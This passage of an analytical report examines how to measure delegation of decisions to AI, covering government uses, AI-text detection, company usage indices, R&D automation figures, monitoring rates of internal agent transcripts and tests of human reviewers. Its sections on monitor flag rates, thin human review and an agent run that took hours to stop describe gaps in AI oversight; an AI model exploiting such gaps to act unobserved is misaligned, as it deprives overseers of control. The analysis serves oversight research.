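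Nevada's unemployment agency arranged with Google in 2024 for a system that reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and drafts a ruling for a human referee. In January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A clinician must review any refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save. Because software may approve a request alone but may not refuse one, a single percentage for the trial would hide the difference between approvals and refusals.

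The stakes may be highest in rule-making. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. One regulation can settle more than a million routine cases, but any count of documents would treat it as one item.

Governments also use AI to read public comments on proposed rules. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, who develops such tools, explains that legal advisers require his projects not to delegate decisions to AI, and argues that this is harder than it sounds. When thousands of people answer a consultation, someone has to sort the replies into themes. Choosing the themes takes judgment, and officials then base their policy choice on them. If a model sorts the replies, it narrows the options before any official considers them. He adds that different outcomes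 don't prove a loss of control, because two teams of civil servants would also sort the replies differently. A fair test would compare the range of conclusions that several human teams reach with the range that teams using the model reach.

### Estimating how much official text a machine wrote

Since few offices disclose AI drafting, researchers have tried to infer it from the writing. One method runs each document through a detector, a program that labels it as human or machine-written. Detectors make two kinds of error. They miss some machine-written texts and wrongly flag some human ones. If p is the true share of machine-written documents, c is the fraction of those that the detector catches, and e is the fraction of human documents that it wrongly flags, then:

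share flagged = p × c + (1 − p) × e

p = (share flagged − e) ÷ (c − e)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rulings are machine-written, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 64 rulings, of which 45 are machine-written and 19 are human. About 30% of its flags are wrong, so it is too unreliable for accusing a particular judge. Researchers can still estimate the share for the whole group well if they know the error rates. With c at 90% and e at 2%, the formula turns the 6.4% flagged back into 5%. But when machine writing is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate substantially. If researchers wrongly believe that e is 1%, they get 6.1%, and if they believe it is 4%, they get 2.8%.

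False alarms also depend on who is writing. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, gave seven detectors essays that people had written for an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as machine-written. Those detectors are now old, but official documents may also look machine-written because their style is plain and repetitive. Researchers would need to measure the false-alarm rate on documents of the same type written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

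Another method estimates the share of machine-written text in a large collection without classifying each document. It uses the fact that language models overuse certain words. Suppose a word occurs in 1 of every 1,000 sentences in old official documents and in 21 of every 1,000 sentences that a model writes on the same subjects. If it now occurs in 5 of every 1,000, the estimated share of machine-written sentences is (5 − 1) ÷ (21 − 1) = 20%. Studies combine many words, which makes the estimate less sensitive to changes in the popularity of any one word.

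Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to several large collections of text in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or heavily modified about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases, 18% in consumer complaints to an American financial regulator and up to 24% in company press releases. When they tested the method on text with a known share of AI writing, its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true share. That is accurate enough for figures this large, but not for distinguishing 2% from 4% in a court's rulings.

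The tests may also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers made the mixtures themselves. Nobody knows the true share of AI-written text in real documents written after 2022. People pick up phrases from the AI text they read, which pushes the estimate up. Newer models write differently and officials rewrite AI drafts, both of which push the estimate down.

Even a perfect estimate of how much text is machine-written would not show who made the decisions. If a judge reaches a decision alone and has a model write up the reasons, the text counts as machine-written although the judge delegated only the drafting. A letter that an official writes by hand counts as human-written, even if the official let a scoring program make the whole decision. Text estimates are therefore best used to choose which offices to investigate. Investigators could then ask an office with a sudden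 rise in machine-written text for its drafts and logs.

### The figures so far, by domain

The table lists the most useful figures for each field, including trading and payments. Only the rows for futures trading and content moderation count actions in both the numerator and the denominator. The other rows give ratios based on people, firms, uses or text, or aren't ratios at all, so the results can't be averaged.

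| Domain | Source | Date | Numerator | Denominator | Result | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures trading | Haynes and Roberts | Nov 2016 to Oct 2018 | Volume traded by automated orders | All volume | About 70% | Exchange records, but old, and mostly about execution |
| Financial firms, UK | Bank of England | 2024 | Fully autonomous uses of AI | All reported uses of AI | 2% | Official survey of 118 firms |
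| Online shopping | IT Masters Mag | 2026 | People who have ever let AI buy something | Consumers surveyed | 8% | Commercial survey, no count of purchases |
| Management, according to managers | OECD | Published 2025 | Managers whose firm has at least one of 15 tools | Managers surveyed | 90% in the US, 79% in four European countries, 40% in Japan | Representative, but the definition is very broad |
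| Management, according to workers | Joint Research Centre | Late 2024 to early 2025 | Workers whose hours software allocates | EU workers | 24% | Large sample, and workers may not know who set the rota |
| Business use, US | U.S. Census Bureau | May 2026 | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | All firms | 19.8% | Regular and official, with low response and a break in November 2025 |
| Content moderation, all platforms | European Commission | 180 days to early Sept 2026 | Restrictions reported as fully automated | All reported restrictions | 43% | Near-complete but unaudited, and one company dominates |
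| Content moderation, TikTok | Trujillo and colleagues | July to Dec 2025 | Restrictions reported as fully automated | TikTok's reported restrictions | 91% | Fairly consistent with TikTok's own report on automation, less so on totals |
| Government systems, US | Federal inventory | 2024 | Uses of AI that agencies list | None | More than 1,700 | Counts systems, with exemptions |
| Official writing | Liang, Zhang and colleagues | Late 2024 | Estimated machine-written text in UN press releases | All text in them | About 14% | Statistical estimate of writing, not of decisions |

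## Measuring delegation from AI companies' own records

Companies that run AI models have better data on delegation than any survey team, because every request to a chatbot or an agent passes through the developer's computers. These can log what the person asked for, what the model did and whether anyone stepped in. The companies publish a small part of this data, covering how customers use their products and, since 2026, how much of their own research they leave to AI.

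### How the Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations

Anthropic began publishing the Anthropic Economic Index in February 2025. For each edition, it samples about a million conversations and removes identifying details. A Claude model matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET, the occupational database that the Agent Delegability Index also uses. The model then sorts the conversations by how the person and Claude divided the work.

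| Group | Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | The person gives an instruction and Claude does the whole task |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Claude does the task, and the person only passes back results such as error messages |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | The person and Claude refine the work together |
| Augmentation | Learning | The person asks for an explanation |
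| Augmentation | Validation | The person does the work and asks Claude to check it |

These are the shares for conversations on Claude's website and apps. The remainder fitted neither group.

| Edition | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 43% | 57% |
| September 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| January 2026 | 45% | 52% |

In the September 2025 edition, directive conversations had grown from 27% to 39% of the total in about eight months, and automation had overtaken augmentation. Most of this shift had reversed by the next edition. The September edition also covered businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Automation made up 77% of their use, which makes sense because when a program sends Claude 10,000 invoices, no person is there to discuss them.

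The five patterns don't show who made the choices. Telling Claude to translate a letter and telling it to plan a week of meals for a diabetic parent both count as directive, but the translation leaves Claude few choices and the meal plan leaves it dozens. Spending an hour refining a business plan with Claude counts as augmentation, even if the person answers "you pick" to every important question.

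For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) added a measure that addresses this by rating how much autonomy the user gives Claude on a five-point scale. The four other new measures cover the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. Anthropic produces all five by asking Claude set questions about the anonymised transcripts.

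The autonomy rating comes closer to measuring delegation than anything else in the index, but a transcript doesn't show what the user does after Claude's last reply. The woman with the meal plan for her father may cook every meal on it, or throw it away and call a dietitian. Claude's plan determines what her father eats only in the first case, but the two transcripts could be identical.

### Counting what a browser agent does

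An agent that acts on websites leaves a better record of what people delegate. In July 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as the user's email.

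Productivity and learning tasks together made up 57% of agentic queries. The two largest narrower categories, courses and shopping for goods, made up 22%. The ten most common of 90 tasks accounted for 55% of queries. Personal use made up 55% of queries, professional use 30% and educational use 16%. People who got the browser early, lived in richer countries or worked in fields such as software and finance were more likely to use the agent.

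These percentages describe the mix of agentic queries. They would be the same whether the agent handled one in a thousand of its users' online tasks or half of them, so they don't show how much browsing people have handed over. Users also don't always delegate a decision when they make an agentic query. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the study counts cases where the agent gathered information or acted, but doesn't show much about who chose. For example, an agent might open twelve shop pages and return a comparison, leaving the user to choose which kettle to buy.

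### What one company's customers can tell us

Neither company's customers are representative of the public. Claude has always attracted many programmers, and people who switched to an unfamiliar browser to try its agent were probably more eager than most to let software act for them. Even a trend in one company's data can be misleading, because the mix of customers and tasks changes.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 conversations, 40 about programming and 60 about other things, and that users automate 70% of the programming conversations and 30% of the rest. The overall share automated is then 28 + 18 = 46%. The company launches a separate tool for programmers, and half the programming conversations move there. The chatbot now has 80 conversations, of which 14 + 18 = 32 are automated, or 40%. The published figure has fallen by six points even though nobody has become more cautious, and the programmers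 who left are probably letting the new tool do more on its own.

Statisticians deal with a similar problem in price indices by holding the basket of goods fixed. An AI company could similarly calculate the automated share within each type of task and weight the results by the task mix of a base year. In the example, this would give 46% both times. This method would still miss any tasks that moved to the new tool unless the company included that tool's records.

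Company logs are more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating national totals. If users of one product give it far more freedom with spreadsheets than with medical questions, other people quite likely do the same. Similarly, people in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues wanted AI to do more of their travel planning than of their mental-health support. A national estimate would require several companies to use the same classification, but at present Anthropic's "automated" conversations and Perplexity's "agentic" queries are different categories.

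### Automation levels in AI research

The most detailed records cover the companies' own research and development (R&D). In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that public tests of AI models cannot show how much the models speed up AI development, and that measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

Epoch AI, an American research organisation, devised a scale for such evidence, on which a rater assigns each task one of six automation levels (AL). The descriptions of AL3 and AL4 below follow *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

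| Level | What the AI does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| AL1 and AL2 | Lesser degrees of help | Most of the task |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | Large chunks, under close direction | Making the calls and joining the pieces together |
| AL4, "AI leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervising, correcting and approving |
| AL5 | The whole task, with full autonomy | Nothing |

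Anthropic applies this scale in its R&D Automation Index, which rates the different kinds of work that go into developing Claude and reports the share that has reached each level. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Claude did at least large chunks of the work on more than 90% of the research, including the 26% it led. Anthropic says Claude does not work fully autonomously on any part of the research it measured, so nothing has reached AL5.

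The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may reflect a large change, but a share above a cut-off can also jump when the underlying change is modest. Suppose a rater classes a task as AI-led once Claude completes at least 80% of it. In February, Claude completes 75% of each of 26 tasks and 50% of each of another 74. By August, it completes 85% of each of the 26, and the rest are unchanged. The AI-led share rises from 0% to 26%, while the average share of a task that Claude completes rises from 56.5% to 59.1%. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's data may look nothing like them. Publishing the share at every level each month would let outsiders see whether a growing share of work was just below AL4 before it crossed.

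Anthropic also notes that its own models rated how much of the work Claude had led. A model may not notice a correction that a researcher made in conversation or on a whiteboard. The choice of rating model can also matter a great deal, as it did for the Agent Delegability Index. Anthropic believes other developers could produce the index from their own data, with a third party to validate it. Researchers could help check the ratings by rating a random sample of their own tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

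Pistillo and colleagues also note that a company-wide share can hide a line of research that AI runs from end to end. Suppose a company has four research projects, each with four tasks: choosing experiments, writing code, running the experiments and analysing the results. If AI leads the coding in every project, it leads 4 of 16 tasks, or 25%. If it leads all four tasks in one project and none in the others, the share is still 25%, but nobody is closely involved at any stage of that project. Pistillo and colleagues would like companies to report levels for each category of task and to mark any line of research in which AI leads every task.

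AL4 is still some way from full delegation. A person sets the goal and approves the output, so people keep formal authority in all of the 26%. Whether they also keep real authority depends on how carefully they supervise, which the rating doesn't measure.

### Agent workdays and the share of code

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has instead published a measure of how much work AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agents therefore accounted for 85% of the total workdays (5.7 ÷ 6.7).

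The usual measure of delegation at Anthropic is the share of code that Claude writes. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026 (the basis for The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), and more than 90% by November, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

The share of code written by Claude can rise by at most another ten points, however much the role of the people directing it changes. So close to its ceiling, the measure can't distinguish between teams that delegate very different amounts of control. A team whose engineers specify each function and read each line could report 95%, and so could a team that types one sentence in the morning and accepts whatever Claude has written by evening.

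Agent workdays have no upper limit, but they can grow without any change in who makes the decisions. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and generated 130 billion tokens. They estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read that much text. The estimate holds up. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, the reading would take about 6.8 million hours, or 4,000 years of 1,700 working hours each.

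If all the agents ran throughout, the project used 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour days. In a hypothetical organisation of 1,000 researchers who each work 20 days a month, people supply 20,000 workdays. This project alone would add 5.5 to that month's ratio of agent to human workdays, almost as much as OpenAI's whole reported figure, without anyone giving up decisions they used to make.

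Quantity measures also tend to overstate how much faster the research goes. Engineers use Amdahl's law to work this out. If a fraction p of a job speeds up by a factor s and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that Anthropic's code output is a poor guide to how much its researchers have sped up, though some of his colleagues disagree. For example, a researcher who spends half her time coding and gets a tool that makes coding ten times as fast will finish the same work 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double her speed. But she may write far more code than before, because experiments that were once too tedious to program are now worth trying.

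### Execution, review and decision-making

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the process by which AI companies pass all of their research functions to internal AI agents. They consider it complete when no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the work. They divide it into three parts, and the quality of the public evidence differs greatly between them.

| Part | What it includes | Best public evidence |
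|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing research code, producing and filtering training data, supplying the feedback that models learn from | More than 90% of merged code at Anthropic |
| Review | Watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work | About 50 transcripts a week reach Anthropic's human safety reviewers |
| Decision-making | Choosing research questions and experiments, and approving steps that are costly or hard to undo | Company statements that people keep the major decisions, with no figure |

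It is useful to measure review separately from execution because AI can take over either without the other. When agents write the code and people check it, people can still catch mistakes. If agents also do the checking, a person may approve a result that no person has examined.

Companies have a strong reason to remove the remaining human steps. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and Pistillo and colleagues cite the company's finding that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. A session that never had to wait would finish in about a fifth of the time. As the other steps speed up, each remaining human step takes up a larger share of the total time, as Amdahl's law implies, and the reason to remove it grows.

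In their report's summary, Pistillo and colleagues claim more about decision-making than their evidence supports. They take the rise from under 1% to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing off "safety assessments and deployment decisions". But people supervise AI-led tasks and approve the results, and such a task may be as ordinary as speeding up a piece of software. Later in the report, Pistillo and colleagues describe decision-making as the least advanced part, with people still setting the overall direction and making the consequential go/no-go decisions, which fits the figures better.

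AI companies have some early signs of change. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful thing a person did was choose the direction. This is a single project that the company chose to write about, so it shows that such an arrangement is possible but not how common it is. For a broader measure, Pistillo and colleagues suggest recording how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments without asking. That seems sensible because computing power is scarce and expensive at these companies, which makes permission to use it a form of authority that accountants could trace.

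They also report that companies expect the process to finish in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI, for instance, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such targets concern delegability, meaning what a system will be able to do. A company could build an automated researcher and still require a person to approve every training run.

### How much of the agents' work people read

Two Anthropic documents contain enough figures to estimate the human review rate. The company's monitoring system, which is itself an AI model, flags one to two transcripts in every thousand as potentially harmful. It raises about 100,000 flags a week. The number of transcripts follows by division:

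transcripts per week = flags per week ÷ share flagged

If the software flags two transcripts per thousand, 100,000 flagged transcripts a week imply a total of 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million. At one per thousand, the total is 100 million. More software filters and summarises the flags, and people read about 50 of the transcripts each week. They therefore read between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts (0.0001% to 0.00005%). Pistillo and colleagues get the same answer. Of the flagged transcripts, people read about one in 2,000.

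The calculation combines a Risk Report from August 2026 with a post from September, so it assumes that the volume of work and the flagging rate were similar in both. It also covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) allows a rough check, since it reports that more than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once. If those agents produced all the transcripts, each would finish one every three to six minutes, day and night. That rate is plausible if most transcripts are short jobs that one agent gives to another, and it suggests that a transcript is a small unit of work.

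The result counts only dedicated safety review, so it is not the share of AI work that people check. Anthropic's engineers also read what their own agents produce, and human code review could hardly be the company's bottleneck if people looked at only one transcript in a million. Nobody has published the share of agents' work that some person reads for any reason, which would be a much better measure of delegated review.

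The low rate means that safety reviewers depend almost entirely on the monitoring model to choose what they see. If they instead read fifty transcripts chosen at random, and one transcript in a thousand contained serious misconduct, they would see at least one such case only 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A good monitor greatly improves those odds, but reviewers get no sign of any type of misconduct it misses. A seeded-flaw test, in which testers plant known errors, would measure how often that happens.

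OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions. That is at least ten times Anthropic's rate, but the two rates aren't comparable because OpenAI's counts sessions that software escalated, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people read.

Anthropic also reports how often its monitors block an action before it happens. According to Infobae, they blocked one in 47,000 decisions by agents, which would be at least 21,000 blocked decisions. The total of more than a billion decisions is one of the very few published counts of AI decisions of any kind, but a "decision" here is probably a single step, such as running a command.

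How quickly people intervene matters as well as how many cases they review. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A count of reviewed cases would include this incident as a success despite the delay.

Pistillo and colleagues worry that a burst of flags could swamp the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear. This worry applies if the company could no longer trust the software that filters the flags and people had to read them all. Otherwise, people don't try to read every flag. Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 a week, so another 5,000 would be a 5% increase.

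### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these figures come from the companies, which chose what to count and when to publish. METR has had the best access of any outsider. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined internal data, interviewed about 15 people, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and that METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Claude.

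METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

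The result depends on which models are in the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and that different analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. An outsider with access only to public models would have had weaker evidence of any acceleration.

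METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, AI contributes 0.8 times the old rate, and without AI the company would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI contributes 0.24 times the old rate.

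The acceleration is weak evidence of delegation, though, because people at Anthropic told METR that it came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. A company can double its speed while its researchers still make the decisions, so speed doesn't measure the share of decisions that AI makes. In this report's terms, adoption is very high but delegation of the most important work is still low. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger part soon.

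METR also looked at informal polls in which staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions in an earlier Anthropic survey. METR had good reason to be careful, because experienced programmers in its 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

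Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share even with METR. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and which of its conclusions depended on it.

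Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable and will apply to many records of delegation, since competitors can learn from an account of what a company has successfully handed to AI. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it other reasons to control what information came out.

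Some of what METR could not verify matters directly for measuring human control. Anthropic reported that 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. METR had planned to check this allocation, but Pistillo and colleagues report that the check dropped out of the assessment partway through.

Even the evidence METR saw was often open to several interpretations. METR found no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as new information arrived, and it says it isn't confident in the finding. Its benchmark measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison.

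On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in a filing on 2 November that it might soon meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That threshold concerns how fast the models improve, so Anthropic could cross it while people still made every important decision, and a company whose models improved slowly could let agents approve its releases without coming near it.

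## Testing whether the people in the process still decide

Most of the figures so far count a human approval as a human decision, whether the person spent an hour on the file or had 90 seconds, like the loan officer in the earlier example. As organisations send more AI work through human approval, the accuracy of these figures depends more on whether the people approving it are really deciding. Airports and laboratories have tested their own reviewers for decades, and much of their method would work for people who check AI.

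### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. It is easy to collect because approval software can log every rejection. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux lists it among the trends he wants to follow, along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks one AI system handles.

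A low override rate can mean that reviewers check each recommendation and find few errors, or that they approve most recommendations without checking. In a hypothetical case where 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer rejects 20, the reviewer may have caught every error or missed them all.

| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Override rate | Errors that get through |
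|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Reviewer who rejects at random | 0.4 on average | 19.6 | 2% | 19.6 |

In general:

override rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of right ones that she rejects by mistake. The formula has the same form as the one for detectors of machine-written text. An office that knows only its override rate can't solve for p, c and f, because it has one equation and three unknowns.

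A trend in the override rate is also ambiguous. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of good recommendations, and the system errs 10% of the time, her override rate is 9.9%. That rate would fall to 2.8% if the system improved and erred only 2% of the time, or if the system stayed the same and she became so tired that she caught only 19% of errors.

High rates of rejecting or editing AI output are also hard to interpret. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in hospital pilots where a language model drafted replies to patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and almost always edited the ones they did use. An edit might make a greeting warmer or correct a dose. Researchers often measure edit distance, roughly how much of the text changed, but deleting the word "not" changes three letters and reverses the advice. Recording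 how often the reviewer changed what happened to the patient would be more useful.

Some organisations judge a system by the quality of the finished work instead. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls the resulting mistake masking, because good reviewers hide the errors of the system they correct. If the system is right a fraction s of the time and reviewers catch a fraction c of its errors, then:

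quality after review = s + (1 − s) × c

In Azevedo's example, the system is right 66.7% of the time (s = 0.667) and reviewers catch 70% of its errors (c = 0.70), so 90% of the finished work is correct. A manager who saw only the 90% might decide that the system no longer needed reviewers, and errors would then rise from 10% to 33%. Azevedo, an independent researcher, also calculates how much review a quality target requires. If the system is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors and the target is 80%, they must review at least 85% of the output. If they caught only 44%, even reviewing everything would leave quality at about 75%. He has tested the wider theory mainly in simulations, but these two results need only arithmetic.

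### Planted errors in airports and laboratories

Airport screeners show why override rates are not enough. Bombs in hand luggage are so rare that a screener who waved every bag through would almost always be right. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The airport knows which images are fake, so it can calculate the share each screener catches. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum rate and let them return only after they pass a test.

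Threat image projection is a seeded-flaw test for X-ray baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted images, while earlier research had found about 80% to 90%. In the same study, 51 screeners then rated 600 of the images. About 34% showed a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

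Unrealistic images may inflate the score. In the extreme case, screeners catch all of the unrealistic 34% because those images look fake. Their rate on the realistic images would then be (88 − 34) ÷ 66, or 82%. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose but needs better images. An office that tests the people who review its AI's work could avoid much of this problem by planting mistakes the AI made in earlier cases.

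The planted images also make screeners better, because people miss more threats when threats are rare and they get little feedback. The 88% therefore applies to screeners under a testing programme, and would probably fall if the airport stopped the testing.

Laboratories have learned that staff can treat a sample differently when they know it is a test. They routinely receive samples whose contents only the organisers know, and in an open test the analysts know which samples these are. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, laboratories sometimes analyse such a sample several times and report the average, when they would analyse an ordinary sample once. Some have reportedly stopped their other work and recalibrated their instruments for the test.

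For example, every clinic in a trial in Tanzania scored 100% on open test samples for syphilis for three months in a row. *The implementation of an external quality assurance method* compares scores like these with checks on the clinics' routine testing. One health centre scored 79% on the open samples over seven months but detected only 37.5% of infections in its routine work. The clinic with the lowest open score, 64%, did well in routine work. There were few infected patients, so the health centre's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 59%, but the two methods clearly did not agree.

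The Houston Forensic Science Center plants blind cases, which examiners aren't told are tests, in sections that range from toxicology to fingerprints. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the centre first studied how real evidence reached each section, so that the invented cases would look the same. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, examiners can often recognise open tests by their packaging and paperwork. Testers should likewise put planted AI errors in the reviewer's normal queue without telling her, and they must withdraw any that she approves before they affect somebody.

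### How often people catch AI errors

Nobody publishes a national or industry-wide catch rate for people who review AI. The available experiments are small and give widely different answers.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria. The experts then saw an AI system's scores and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that experts use the system critically. The experts did better than chance, but they missed more than half of the errors even though they had already watched and scored each video themselves,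 which few office reviewers have time to do.

Radiologists in another experiment did worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. As the review notes, the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from AI.

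Clinicians who read heart traces seem to have been more alert. *Black Box Warning* reports that they accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. That implies they caught about 75% of the errors, though in 10% of cases the mistake led to unnecessary treatment. Some of the variation may be explained by how hard an answer is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to software more when its output is difficult to verify.

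| Reviewers | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 12 teaching experts | Altered AI scores for videos | 44% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong suggestions on mammograms | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong suggestions on mammograms | 45.5% |
| Clinicians | Wrong automated diagnoses from heart traces | About 75% |

What people see before they decide also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind a system would pass to a person. The model had answered 76 of them wrongly. When people saw its two most likely answers, they did much better on the questions it had answered correctly but not significantly better on the others, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People who worked through smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this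 pattern.

A reviewer may also have good reason not to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) studies this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up lines of a company's accounts to check a draft. Each lookup took 3 minutes, and each missed error lost 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine.

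The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but the arithmetic applies to them. If a system errs in 2% of drafts, a full check saves an average of 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes but takes 27. A sensible reviewer will check less as the system improves. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model approved unchecked proposals for a similar reason, and in both cases control shifts without anyone being careless.

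### Correcting the share for weak review

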